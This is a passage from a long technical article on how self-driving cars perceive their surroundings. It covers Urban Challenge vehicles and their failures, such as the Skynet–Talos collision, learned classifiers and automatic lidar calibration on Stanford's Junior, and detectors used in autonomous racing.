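- sloping road: 0, 1, 2, 3. The halves average 0.5 and 2.5, a difference of 2.
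- kerb: 0, 0, 12, 12. The halves average 0 and 12, a difference of 12.

The detector started with large windows and repeatedly halved them, so it could find both a broad bank of earth and a sharp kerb. At each size, it estimated the normal value for road from the points it had labelled as road so far. It checked whether each value differed from that estimate by more than a fixed threshold for that window size. In the example, a threshold of 5 would separate the kerb from the slope. A reviewer can see what the method must miss, such as a grass verge level with the tarmac.

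Boss relied on this detector less in the race than its ingenious design suggests. Boss could use kerbs to estimate the shape of an unknown road, but the team switched that estimator off for the final because DARPA's waypoints and aerial photographs showed the roads well enough. People traced the lanes from the photographs by hand to make a map, and Boss corrected its position by matching the painted lines its lasers detected to that map. The correction exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes of the race and peaked at 2.5 metres. Without it, Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane.

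### What testing found and what it left

Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously in 16 months of development. The team wrote a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction, and repeated tests from it to check that new code had not broken old behaviour. Endurance runs exposed faults that shorter tests missed, including a 2-millimetre gash in a wire that cut all the car's electrical power.

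This was serious testing, but it can't support a strong claim about reliability. Even if Boss had passed 250 situations without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate per situation. That bound assumes a random sample of the situations Boss would meet, but the team wrote the situations itself. Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that it is too easy to "teach to the test" and say they added unscripted traffic for this reason. They call verifying a system that senses and interacts with the world "as of yet impossible".

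The qualifying rounds exposed a bad rule in Boss's software. Boss backed off a kerb during a U-turn and raised a cloud of dust, which the lasers detected as an obstacle. Normally the software would have deleted the obstacle once the dust settled, but this one was on the edge of Boss's blind spot, where a rule prevented the software from clearing obstacles. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it had moved enough to detect that the space was empty. The team then removed the rule.

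In the final, two perception errors had visible effects. The first came from a calibration error in Boss's main lidar. As the car went over a bump leaving a dirt road, the calibration error and the slope of the ground together caused Boss to detect the ground as an obstacle. Boss stopped for a long time, then crept onto the tarmac as the phantom obstacles shifted each time it moved.

The other error was more dangerous. An oncoming robot partly hid its own chase car, and Boss's tracker briefly estimated the wrong orientation for a vehicle, which made that vehicle seem to be turning into Boss's lane. Boss swerved and braked, and ended up very close to a concrete barrier. DARPA happened to pause the whole course at that moment, which interrupted the manoeuvre. Afterwards, the planner calculated that Boss had too little room to move. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute,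 until its position estimate drifted by 2 centimetres and the planner found a path.

Boss got out of such situations with a recovery system that tried increasingly risky manoeuvres. On a road, it first aimed for a point 20 metres ahead, then for points further on, then for one 10 metres behind to get a different view. If these attempts failed and the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, the software chose a random nearby goal. The system ignored obstacle data when choosing recovery goals, so phantom obstacles could not affect the choice, but the planner still looked for a path clear of obstacles.

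The recovery system acted 17 times during the final. According to Urmson and colleagues' 2009 article, its first step solved 14 of the problems, usually without onlookers noticing. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes Boss spent in recovery. In one case, the planner failed to update its list of moving obstacles, so it kept treating the lane as blocked after the car ahead had left. Boss eventually made a U-turn and drove an extra 2.7 kilometres.

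This persistence helped Boss win, and it suited a course where an obstacle that did not go away was often a false detection. It is riskier on a street where the obstacle may be a pedestrian.

### Two sets of rules meet at a junction

About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet reached a junction with a road called Main Circuit, followed by its chase car and then Talos. Skynet pulled out, stopped and reversed. Talos passed the chase car, waited at the stop line, then drove out to the left of Skynet and turned right across its front. Skynet was moving forward again, and the two cars collided at walking pace, causing minor scrapes. The joint study uses logs from both cars to trace what each program calculated.

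Skynet's trouble began when its software formed a lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines. At this sharp turn, the lane included a row of concrete barriers, which left little room to drive. The planner kept the car in the lane, so a small error in a barrier's estimated position could make the turn seem impossible. Driving close to the barriers also increased the errors, because some of Skynet's lidars and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

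Skynet's tracker matched each new reading to a tracked obstacle, a step called data association. It kept several possible assignments, chosen partly at random, and weighted them by probability. At the junction it assigned some readings wrongly, and a phantom obstacle appeared in the lane. The tracker deleted it after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked and begun a recovery, which made Skynet reverse.

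After that, the recovery rules made the planner ignore small obstacles and, when this failed, stop restricting its path to the lane boundaries. The planner still found no way forward and started a timer. The path cleared just as Talos was coming past. One layer of the planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundary, even though Skynet no longer used that boundary to restrict its own path. Skynet's side lasers could not measure velocity, and Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the impact.

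Talos's problem was simpler, because its lidar software classified anything slower than 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) as stationary, and Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second. Talos's planner therefore treated Skynet as a group of fixed objects. It predicted no movement for them and planned a path close around them, even though a car at Skynet's speed closes a 3-metre gap in two seconds.

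MIT's team first tried to identify cars by their size, but this raised too many false alarms in cluttered streets. Detecting movement worked better, except that fixed objects could seem to move as Talos drove past. For instance, when a lidar detects a wall through a gap, the visible part of the wall shifts as the car moves, and the software can register the shift as motion. The team raised the speed threshold to suppress these false detections and accepted that the software would miss slow vehicles as a result.

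Leonard and colleagues name slow objects as a weakness of their tracker, and add that the planner keeps the car away from all obstacles. That safeguard failed at the junction. Talos had to enter Main Circuit at a shallow angle because its software treated the left edge of the lane as a hard limit. The planner therefore accepted a path close to Skynet, despite penalizing it heavily. The road was one-way, so no oncoming traffic justified such a strict limit. When Skynet moved and no safe path remained, Talos braked hard but kept the steering from its last plan, which made it turn and hit Skynet.

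Talos's software detected 0.55 seconds before impact that its path was blocked. DARPA's pause came 0.15 seconds later, too late to prevent the collision, even though the human monitor was watching and had a working stop button.

Other incidents that day support the diagnosis. Ninety minutes earlier, Talos had hit Caroline, which was moving forward slowly, after treating it as a fixed obstacle. Later, Talos turned across the path of Ben, another slow-moving vehicle that it had classified as static. But when Odin moved off quickly at another junction, Talos detected the motion, braked and steered away.

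### Could a careful reader have found the faults?

Readable code is supposed to let a reviewer predict failures. The collision is a good test of this because the study names the rules involved. The right-hand column below gives a judgement about each rule.

| Rule or fault | What went wrong | Could reading the code have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Talos: below 3 m/s, an object is static | No prediction for a creeping car | Yes, and the team knew of the weakness |
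| Talos: static objects inside a junction are signs, islands or trees | No safety gap around a stopped car | Yes, by asking about a car that stops there |
| Talos: in an emergency, brake and keep the last steering | It steered into Skynet while braking | Yes |
| Talos: a map bug made the lane 3 metres too wide | It passed the chase car instead of queuing | Perhaps, but a test with a merge before a junction would be surer |
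| Skynet: straight lines between waypoints mark the lane | The lane included concrete barriers | Only with the course map, which arrived 24 hours before the race |
| Skynet: cars outside the lane do not matter | It left Talos out of its plan | Yes |
| Skynet: partly random data association | A phantom obstacle | Only that it could happen, not when |

A good reviewer could have found most of these problems separately. Predicting the collision was much harder because the collision required several of them at once, across two programs whose developers had not planned for each other's software. Fletcher and colleagues blame "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures".

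Finding a bad threshold also doesn't reveal a better one. If MIT's team had lowered the limit to 1 metre per second, Talos would probably have detected Skynet's movement, but it would also have braked for more walls it mistook for moving objects. Remembering which objects had moved, as Boss did, might have helped more. Skynet had driven up to the junction and kept stopping and starting, so Boss's rules could have kept it on the list of traffic even while it stood still.

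Even perfect detection would not have enabled Talos to predict what Skynet was about to do. Earlier in the race, DARPA had paused Skynet in the oncoming lane. Ben had just passed it on the road, so there was enough room, but Ben's chase driver mounted the kerb rather than cross close in front of Skynet, to allow for what it might do next. DARPA's traffic drivers could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels for clues. None of the rules in the table covers a stationary vehicle that is occupied or active.

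### Did the event favour hand-written perception?

The papers on Boss and Talos describe hand-built obstacle detectors based on geometry, filters and thresholds. Talos's main lidar detector looked for returns at least 25 centimetres above the estimated ground and required support from several lasers. Leonard and colleagues also outline Junior's tracker, which fitted rectangles to laser points. None of these methods resembles even Stanley's detector from two years earlier, which was tuned on data.

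It is less clear whether Skynet used learned perception. It carried a rear-facing camera with vehicle-detection software from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. The software was proprietary, and the joint study does not say whether Mobileye had trained it on data. These papers show that the winner did not need learned perception, but they do not describe Odin's or Ben's detectors, so they cannot rule out that another finisher used it.

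The event gave hand-written methods several advantages. Teams had a map of the roads, and new lidars measured the shape of the surroundings directly. There were no pedestrians or cyclists, so a detector gained little from telling one kind of road user from another. The scoring probably helped too. A phantom obstacle delayed a team whenever it appeared, but a chase driver might intervene if the detector missed a real one. It therefore made sense to tune a detector against false alarms, as MIT did.

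Learned detectors were also weak in 2007, several years before deep networks transformed image recognition. MIT's team tried Mobileye's system and found that it tracked cars well from the front and rear on highways, but failed on the tight bends, clutter and varied viewing angles of the Urban Challenge. After the race, Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded images. It found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames, and mistook trees and background clutter for vehicles. They suggest that even these patchy detections might have helped Talos start tracking Skynet, and propose combining such a detector with the rules about movement.

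Hand-engineering was a sensible choice for this course with the tools available. As in 2005, though, the result doesn't show which method is better in general, because no team ran both in the same car. In a 2009 article, Urmson and colleagues expected machine learning to suit many of the remaining problems, including modelling city traffic better, because the models needed are too complicated to write by hand. Stanford's team later tried this on Junior, training a classifier to recognise what the car's lasers had detected.

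## Junior after 2007: a learned obstacle classifier and lasers that calibrate themselves

On the Urban Challenge course, a perception module could treat anything that moved as a car, but on a public street the moving object may be a child on a bicycle. In the three years after the race, the Stanford team rebuilt much of the software of its entry, a Volkswagen Passat called Junior, for ordinary traffic. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving*, by Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, describes the result. The team added a classifier, trained in advance on labelled recordings, that recognises pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and programs that calibrate Junior's main lidar from driving data, without targets or manual measurements.

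### From a cluster of points to a pedestrian

Hand-written code handled the first part of recognition. It removed the ground from each lidar scan and grouped neighbouring points among the rest into clusters, using a flat grid to save time. Each cluster produced by this step, called segmentation, was supposed to contain exactly one object. A Kalman filter then followed each cluster from scan to scan and estimated its position and velocity. The output was a track, a series of small point clouds that should all show the same object.

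Two learned classifiers labelled the tracks. One used the object's shape in each scan, and the other used its movement over the whole track. The team trained both by boosting, a method that builds a classifier out of many simple rules, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. The training program adds the rules one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

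A Bayes filter, which updates a probability as evidence arrives, combined the two classifiers' answers. Suppose the software starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a new object is a pedestrian, and the shape in each scan is twice as typical of a pedestrian as of anything else. Each scan then doubles the odds:

odds after n scans = (1/10) × 2ⁿ

The lidar turns ten times a second, so after one second the odds are about 102 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian. Uncertain classifications of single scans can therefore add up to a confident classification of a track. But the multiplication treats each scan as independent evidence, and two scans a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If something about the object causes the classifier to get one scan wrong, it will probably get ten in a row wrong, and the filter will assign high odds to the wrong class.

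Teichman, Levinson and Thrun (2011) published the labelled data in *The Stanford Track Collection*. It contains about 14,000 tracks that Junior's lidar recorded on the road and while parked at junctions. According to Teichman's paper on the classifier, the tracks came from only about one hour of recordings on busy campus streets and at junctions.

### A pedestrian and a pole

Levinson and colleagues report that the classifier is about 98% accurate when tracking and segmentation are correct. But when a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing, the segmentation groups him with the button's pole, and the system does not recognise him.

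The learned classifier receives this pedestrian and the pole as a single shape that hardly moves. Retraining it on more pedestrians would do little to help unless the examples included people merged with poles. The hand-written rule that joins neighbouring points is easy to read, and a reviewer could have predicted that it would merge a person with whatever he touches. The team knew this and named segmentation and tracking failures as the main limitation of its recognition system.

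It is also a bad place to fail, since somebody pressing that button is about to cross the road. A planner that avoids every cluster would still avoid the merged one, but the car loses the information that this obstacle may start walking. Levinson and colleagues wanted the classifier to provide such information to help Junior decide who goes first at a junction.

The 98% therefore applies to only one stage of the system. If the hand-written stages isolated 90% of pedestrians correctly and the classifier recognised 98% of those, the whole system would recognise about 88% of pedestrians (0.90 × 0.98), assuming it recognised none of the rest. Levinson and colleagues give no figure for the earlier stages, so the system's actual recognition rate is unknown. Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on one class. If pedestrians made up 5% of the tracks, a classifier could miss 40% of them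 and still score 98%, provided it made no other mistakes.

Segmenting first was still a sensible choice in 2010. It separated each object from its background, and the classifier then had only a short list of clusters to check. Junior could hardly have checked every possible position in the scan in real time.

The group's next method depended even more on the hand-written stages. Teichman and Thrun (2011), in *Tracking-based semi-supervised learning*, trained a classifier from three hand-labelled tracks and reported accuracy comparable to training on fully labelled data. This works because the tracker links many views of one object, so a label for one view can serve for the others. A tracking mistake could therefore put wrong labels into the training data as well as spoil the output. The test set again excluded segmentation and tracking errors.

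### What half a degree does

All these stages depend on the calibration. An error in the lidar's assumed direction shifts each object sideways by

shift = distance × tan(error)

| Error in angle | Shift at 30 m | Shift at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.05 m | 0.17 m |
| 0.25° | 0.13 m | 0.44 m |
| 0.5° | 0.26 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.52 m | 1.75 m |

A car 1.9 metres wide has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side in a 3.7-metre lane, so a half-degree error makes a car 100 metres ahead appear almost to touch the lane line. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) uses the same situation to explain the danger. An error in one direction makes the car ahead appear to be in the next lane, and the vehicle may not brake for it. An error in the other direction makes a car in the next lane appear to be straight ahead, and the vehicle may brake unnecessarily in front of the traffic behind.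 An error in pitch instead makes the ground appear higher or lower, much as Stanley's pose errors did when they produced phantom obstacles.

Technicians can measure the angles against targets. *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast version designed for factories and repair shops. But the calibration can become wrong later if a bracket bends or a stone hits the sensor. Miller, Teichman and Thrun, who worked on calibrating groups of depth cameras, point out that if one camera is bumped, the whole routine must be repeated, which they call a serious obstacle wherever no engineer is looking after the equipment.

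### Making 64 beams agree about a wall

Junior's lidar was harder to calibrate than a single-beam scanner because each of its 64 beams has its own angles and distance error. The Stanford program relied on one weak assumption, that points in the world tend to lie on continuous surfaces. When the calibration is wrong, the points that different beams return from a wall form separate sheets instead of a single thin one, so the wall looks thick and blurred.

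An energy function turns this blur into a number:

J = Σ w · (η · (p − m))²

Here p is a point from one beam, and m is the nearest point from a neighbouring beam. The arrow η is perpendicular to the surface at m, so η · (p − m) is the distance from p to that surface. The sum runs over all points and all pairs of neighbouring beams. If p lies 3 centimetres in front of a wall and 10 centimetres further along it than m, it adds 3² = 9 to the total. The 10 centimetres along the wall add nothing, so the two beams don't have to hit the same spot. The weight w is 1 for close pairs and 0 for pairs further apart than a set limit, so that a point on a lamp post isn't matched with one on the house behind it.

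To calibrate the beams, the program collected points from a stretch of driving, calculated how J would change with each beam parameter, and adjusted the parameters step by step to reduce J. In one example, Levinson and colleagues used ten seconds of data to go from an unrealistically bad calibration to one more accurate than the manufacturer's. To find the lidar's position and angle on the car, the program calculated J for a grid of candidates, then repeated the search on finer grids. It recovered the position to within 1 centimetre.

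The 1 centimetre position result matters less for safety than the angle result, because a position error shifts a measured point by the same amount at any distance, while the shift from an angle error grows with distance. The overview reports only that the program resolves the angles much more finely than a person can measure by hand. *Automatic laser calibration, mapping, and localization for autonomous vehicles* (Levinson, 2011) also reports that the automatic method is more accurate than traditional techniques and needs only seconds of driving in an unknown environment.

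The formula also implies that some stretches of driving can't fully determine the lidar's position and orientation. On an empty, level car park, every beam returns points from one flat plane. Turning the assumed lidar direction left or right slides those points along the plane without changing J, so J cannot determine the heading. A wall or a parked van would fix this. When the car drives straight ahead on a smooth road, J cannot determine the lidar's sideways position. If the program assumes that the lidar sits 10 centimetres too far to the left, the whole map moves 10 centimetres to the left, every surface stays thin, and J stays the same. The car has to turn before this error blurs the map, and it has to pitch or roll before an error in the sensor's height does.

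A calibrator that doesn't account for this will still return a value for the undetermined parameter, but it will mostly reflect noise. A safer program changes each parameter slightly and checks how much J rises. If J barely rises, the program keeps the parameter's old value until a scene provides better data.

### Correcting the camera and laser on the road

An engineer can run the energy-function method once, inspect the calibration values and freeze them. Levinson and Thrun (2013), in *Automatic Online Calibration of Cameras and Lasers*, adjusted the alignment between camera and lidar while the vehicle was moving. Like Stanley's camera module, their method is adaptive, so its settings depend on where the car has just been.

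The method relies on an object's outline usually showing up in both the laser and camera data. Where the laser distance jumps, say from a parked van to the street behind it, the camera image should have an edge. The program projects the distance jumps onto the image and scores how well they land on edges. It then tries raising, lowering and keeping each of the six alignment values (three positions and three angles), which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations including the current one. Nearly all the changes make the score worse if the current alignment is right, but about half improve it if the alignment is wrong.

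This quickly tests whether the sensors are still aligned, and it takes much less computation than finding the best alignment from scratch. To follow slow drift, the program moves to the best-scoring neighbour and repeats. In several experiments covering thousands of frames, Levinson and Thrun detected every misalignment within one second after it exceeded 0.25 degrees or 10 centimetres, and tracked rotational drift with a mean error of 0.10 degrees. At 100 metres, those angles correspond to 44 and 17 centimetres, which is accurate enough to place most cars in the correct lane.

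The 100% detection rate calls for some caution because successive frames of one drive are far from independent tests. The method also has a structural weakness, since the alarm and the corrector use the same score. If a wrong alignment scores better than all its neighbours, the corrector will settle there and the alarm will not go off. Levinson and Thrun acknowledge that the score can have several peaks, but argue that in practice it is well behaved around the true alignment and almost everywhere else.

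Later results on other data are less reassuring. In *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, Ma and Yan (2026) tested correctors based on the same idea on 27 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. They deliberately misaligned the sensors and had the program correct the error. When the initial error was mild, 1.25 degrees on average, the basic version increased it to 6.24 degrees. When it was severe, 7.52 degrees, the program reduced it only to 7.34. In a closer look at mild cases, the program found a wrong alignment that scored better than the true one 93.1% of the time. Ma and Yan suggest a plausible cause, which is that leaves, shadows and road texture fill an outdoor image with edges unrelated to distance.

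Their basic version differs from the 2013 method in ways that probably hurt its results. It used single frames, whereas Levinson and Thrun combined about a second of data, and it searched almost 14 degrees in each direction instead of taking small steps. But small steps would not have avoided the problem entirely. When Ma and Yan varied one angle at a time around the true alignment, the best score was half a degree to one degree away from the true angle on two of the three axes. On the third, the score kept improving towards the edge of the range they tested.

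Combining 20 frames reduced severe rotation errors by 2.52 degrees on average but increased the position error by 18 centimetres. A second version, which also used 20 frames, replaced the edge filter with a small neural network but still relied on the score. It reduced severe rotation errors by 5.22 degrees on nine recordings not used in training. With mild errors, which are more likely on a car that left the factory in good condition, this learned version produced no clear change in rotation and increased the position error by 33 centimetres.

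Other published errors are far smaller. In *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a mean error of 2.97 millimetres per axis for LCCNet, a neural network that corrects the alignment directly, when tested on real recordings with artificial misalignments. They warn that different studies use different references and statistics for such figures. An error of millimetres in one test can therefore be consistent with a failure by tens of centimetres in another.

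### Verifying the rule that changes the numbers

The values of an adaptive calibrator keep changing, so testers have to examine its update rule, which computes new values from the current ones and recent sensor data. Unlike pedestrian recognition, this rule can have a written specification. If the calibration is correct, the rule should keep it within some tolerance. After a known disturbance, the rule should bring the calibration back within that tolerance in a set time. If the scene doesn't determine a parameter, the rule should leave it unchanged.

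The easiest test is to start a calibration program at the correct values and see whether it stays there. Ma and Yan's programs failed this test. The learned, single-frame version moved more than half a degree away from the true alignment in 99.15% of frames. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the edge-based versions moved 8 to 10 degrees away in more than 90% of scenes. Testing only with large starting errors would not have revealed this, because a program that always moves to the same wrong answer can reduce a large error by accident.

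The number of trials also matters. Frames from one drive share the same street and light, so Ma and Yan calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole recordings. Twenty-seven recordings count as 27 trials, however many frames they contain. Even if the rule worked in all 27, the upper bound on the share of recordings in which it fails would be about 11% (3/27). Knocking a sensor 300 times in the same car park would provide little evidence about motorways.

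Stanley's designers limited the damage from their adaptive camera by letting it control only the speed. A calibrator is harder to confine because every laser point passes through it on the way to the detector, but engineers can limit the size of its corrections. They need to limit the total distance from the stored factory value as well as each step, because a calibrator restricted to 0.001 degrees per second can still move an angle by half a degree in a little over eight minutes. With a total limit of 0.3 degrees, for example, a faulty calibrator can shift an object at 100 metres by at most 0.52 metres from where the stored value would put it, and engineers can test the rest of the vehicle against a shift of that size.

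Slow drift and a sudden knock need different responses. The rule can correct a drift of a tenth of a degree, which is within the limit. But if a branch turns the lidar by 2 degrees, the rule reaches the limit and leaves an error of 1.7 degrees. The program must treat reaching the limit as a fault and slow or stop the car. Returning to the stored value would be worse, because the sensor is no longer in the position that value describes.

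Falling back to stored values works in the opposite case, when the sensor has barely moved and the corrector is wrong. Ma and Yan measured this by feeding the alignment to a program that estimates the car's path from camera and lidar. The path error, averaged over correct, mildly wrong and severely wrong starting alignments, was 7.46 metres when the program kept the starting alignment and 20.47 metres when it accepted every correction. With the true alignment, the error would have been 4.52 metres, so accurate corrections could have reduced it.

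They had hoped to accept only corrections with a high confidence score. Given one helpful and one harmful correction, the score ranked the helpful one higher 75% of the time, above their target of 70%, but this came from mixing the mild and severe cases. The score was higher when the initial error was large, and large errors were also the ones that the program sometimes reduced. Within the mild group the score did no better than guessing, at 51%, and within the severe group it reached 65%. A score based on whether repeated searches reached the same answer did better in some cases. No threshold on the observable signals met the safety conditions while still accepting useful corrections, so the final guard rejected all 2,748 candidates. These results are a good reason to test the guard as thoroughly as the corrector, but they don't show that online calibration is impossible, since they cover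 only artificial misalignments, one camera and a few fairly simple correctors.

### Agreement and the wrong sensor

Comparing two sensors can miss calibration errors, because the sensors can agree and both be wrong. Lee and colleagues built six identical rigs, each with a lidar and a camera on a precisely machined frame, so they knew the true distance between the two. The estimated positions were off by 7.57 millimetres on average, and the error varied between lidars. The cause was a small error in the vertical angles of the laser beams, which the calibration program had masked by placing the lidar slightly out of position.

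A common check compares two cameras through the lidar. Let A and B be the estimated transformations from the lidar to each camera, and suppose both contain the same error E. The transformation between the cameras then comes out as

(A E)(B E)⁻¹ = A E E⁻¹ B⁻¹ = A B⁻¹

The error cancels out in the consistency check, so the check passes anyway. Correcting the beam angles reduced the mean position error to 3.04 millimetres and improved the angles between walls in separate test scenes, but hardly changed the result of the consistency check. A few millimetres won't endanger anyone on a road, and the correction used a checkerboard rather than live traffic, but large errors would cancel in the same way. An independent check needs a reference that does not depend on the suspect sensor, such as the machined frame in this experiment.

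Agreement also doesn't show which sensor has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues note that online methods generally learn to correct the lidar towards the camera, which misaligns a correct lidar if the camera is the one that moved. They ran four object detectors with a 3-degree error in the lidar and then with the opposite error in the camera, so that the disagreement between the sensors was identical. The detectors lost much of their performance with the lidar error and little with the camera error. Correcting the lidar when the camera has moved can therefore make a fairly harmless fault serious.

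FlowCalib checks the lidar against the vehicle's own motion. When a car drives 10 metres straight ahead, a stationary tree should move 10 metres straight back in the lidar data. If the lidar is turned by 1 degree, the tree also appears to slide 17 centimetres sideways. FlowCalib estimates this movement for every point and passes it to a neural network, along with hand-engineered features such as its angle.

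The network classified 81.16% of the samples correctly. It recognised errors between 2 and 5 degrees about 90% of the time, but caught only 24.73% of the cases in which pitch alone was wrong. Tahiraj and colleagues suggest that pitch errors are harder to detect because they move the whole scene up or down uniformly. The network also wrongly flagged 187 of 714 aligned samples, or 26%. The dataset provides two such samples per second, so a car that acted on each one would get a false warning about every two seconds. Combining many samples would reduce the false warnings, but by less than if the mistakes were independent. The tests also used human labels to remove moving objects, and a car on the road does not have those labels. The network is a useful first attempt at identifying which sensor is at fault, but it could not yet replace a technician.

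### Calibration in production cars

Carmakers already sell cars whose cameras calibrate themselves, with tighter restrictions on when other systems in the car can use the calibration. According to Tesla's instruction page *Calibrating Cameras*, the process typically takes 20 to 25 miles of driving, and the car's screen shows its progress. Until calibration is complete, Tesla withholds some features, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure avoidance.

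The scene matters for these cameras too. Tesla recommends the middle lane of a wide motorway with clear markings, presumably because long parallel lines are good evidence of where a camera is pointing. A straight road is ideal for this method but poor for finding the position of Junior's lidar, so each method needs its own list of good calibration roads. If a camera has shifted, for instance after a windscreen replacement, Tesla instructs the owner to clear the calibration and start again, which still requires someone to know that the camera moved.

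### Why Junior kept its driver

Stanford's race cars had run with nobody inside, but the later, more capable Junior always had a safety driver. Levinson and colleagues explain that race software has to recover or restart whatever happens, because stopping means losing. On public roads safety came first, so the driver took over whenever the software had a problem or something unexpected happened. The closed race course had also been easier than a public street, with wide roads and speeds under 35 mph.

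Junior drove hundreds of miles autonomously in varied weather and light, but on drives lasting hours it still needed an occasional switch to manual control. Construction zones and accident scenes remained unsolved problems. The team also used a weaker learned component, a sign detector, to help people draw the maps, where they had time to correct its mistakes. 89% of its detections were correct, which was enough to save the mapmakers effort.

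A safety driver is well placed to catch the failure at the crosswalk, since anyone looking through the windscreen can tell a man from a pole. But the driver can't see a calibration error such as a lidar turned by half a degree, and the first sign may be the car braking for an empty lane or failing to brake for an occupied one.

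## Car and drone races since 2021: learned and hand-built detectors compared

When university teams raced full-size driverless cars in 2021, they could download neural networks that found vehicles in lidar data. The Indy Autonomous Challenge gave nine teams the same car, a Dallara AV-21 with lidars, radars and cameras, and left the software to them. The first event, at Indianapolis on 23 October 2021, was a time trial that ended with two obstacles to avoid. In the second, at Las Vegas on 7 January 2022, two cars at a time took turns overtaking each other at rising speeds. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) won at Indianapolis and came second at Las Vegas. Its car ran a learned detector and a hand-built one side by side on the same lidar data.

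### Two lidar detectors in one car

*TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz, Betz and colleagues, 2022) explains that both detectors received data from the same hand-written filters, which deleted points outside the track, averaged neighbouring points and removed the ground. In one example, the filters cut a scan from 74,302 points to 11,995.

The learned detector was PointRCNN, a published network that TUM retrained to find only racing cars. No labelled scans of these cars existed before the first track tests, so the team began with simulated scans and then labelled real ones by hand. Once the network could find the other car in half of the scans, the team used it to label more recordings and checked its labels. The training data contained only racing cars, so the network could not detect other objects, such as debris.

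The hand-built detector was there to find everything else. It needed no training data. It grouped nearby points into small clusters, such as a wheel or a front wing, and joined these into larger ones. The software discarded any cluster larger than a racing car. This rule worked only with a single opponent on the track, presumably because two cars side by side could merge into one oversized cluster and be discarded. Both detectors also relied on the same filters, so if these deleted a low piece of debris along with the ground, neither detector could find it.

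Each detector sent a list of objects to a hand-written tracker, which also received lists from a radar program and a camera network. The tracker merged detections that were close together, deleted those outside the track, and matched the rest to objects it was already following so that the total distance between matched positions was as small as possible. It rejected any match where the distance exceeded a fixed limit. Every tracked object had a counter that went up when a detection matched it and down when none did, and the tracker dropped the object when the counter reached zero. One detector could start a track without a matching detection from the other, which reduces misses but lets in more false alarms.

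The published figures don't show which lidar detector was better. In *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing*, Karle, Fent and colleagues (2023) tested the tracker on recordings from TUM's Las Vegas semifinal and final, which include output from the clustering detector and the radar but not from the neural network.

| | Neural lidar detector | Lidar clustering | Radar |
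|---|---|---|---|
| Scans or lists per second | about 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Longest detection at Las Vegas | not reported | 98 m | 105 m |
| Average delay before tracking | not reported | 151 ms | 62 ms |
| Precision of tracks | not reported | 59% | 32% |
| Miss rate | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Precision here is the share of tracks that followed a real car steadily. Most of the other tracks also came from real cars, which the tracker picked up at the edge of sensor range and soon lost, so the 59% figure understates the share of tracks that came from real cars. With both sensors, precision was 50%. Nobody had recorded the cars' true positions, so Karle and colleagues could not calculate a miss rate.

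### The spin at Las Vegas

TUM lost the Las Vegas final to the Italian team PoliMOVE after swerving to avoid a car that wasn't there. PoliMOVE was overtaking on the outside when a large number of reflections delayed TUM's lidar data by 200 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 70 metres per second to travel 14 metres. The tracker normally compensated for delays by comparing each detection with its estimate of the object's position at the time of the scan. This time it had wrongly estimated that PoliMOVE was turning towards the inside of the track, so the real car was too far from the estimated position to match.

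The tracker therefore started a new track for the real car and kept the old one, whose counter was at its maximum. The old track drifted to TUM's position. The planner steered away from it, towards the side where the real car was passing, and calculated the available grip as if the banking would help TUM's car turn. The car was turning right on a circuit banked for left turns, so its rear tyres lost grip and it spun.

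The tracking error came from hand-written rules, and Betz and colleagues say the team knew about each weakness beforehand and had accepted it as a trade-off. Karle and colleagues' tests show why the rules were hard to fix. The maximum counter let the tracker keep an unmatched object for about two seconds. Halving the counter would have removed the phantom sooner, but it reduced precision from 50% to 46% because the tracker also dropped real cars more often. Tightening the matching limit to 2 metres reduced precision to 23%.

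TUM also limited its use of learning. A neural network predicted the paths of other cars, but the software switched to a simple rule when a prediction failed a quality check. The team tried letting the network keep learning during the race, but chose a frozen network instead because that feature wasn't robust enough.

### Abu Dhabi and Imola

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) moved racing from ovals to a Formula 1 circuit. Eight teams took part in its first event, in April 2024, and TUM won the four-car final. In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) report that the team kept both lidar detectors but shrank the neural network, which then needed only 4,000 of about 200,000 points and took 19.8 milliseconds per scan, a quarter of the original time. They describe its accuracy as similar but give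 no figure. The system tracked cars at up to 200 metres, about twice the longest range in the Las Vegas data. The lidars were also different, so the improvement can't be credited to the software alone.

In an earlier round, TUM's car ran into an opponent it was trying to overtake. The software had predicted that the opponent would continue to the inside of the bend, but the opponent braked early. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the crash to this wrong prediction, not to a missed detection. The prediction came from a hand-written rule that assumed opponents would follow a fast racing line and keep the same speed relative to it.

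The fastest driverless car in 2024 was 10 seconds a lap slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026). The paper reports that both lap times and racing improved drastically in the second season. TUM won that season as well.

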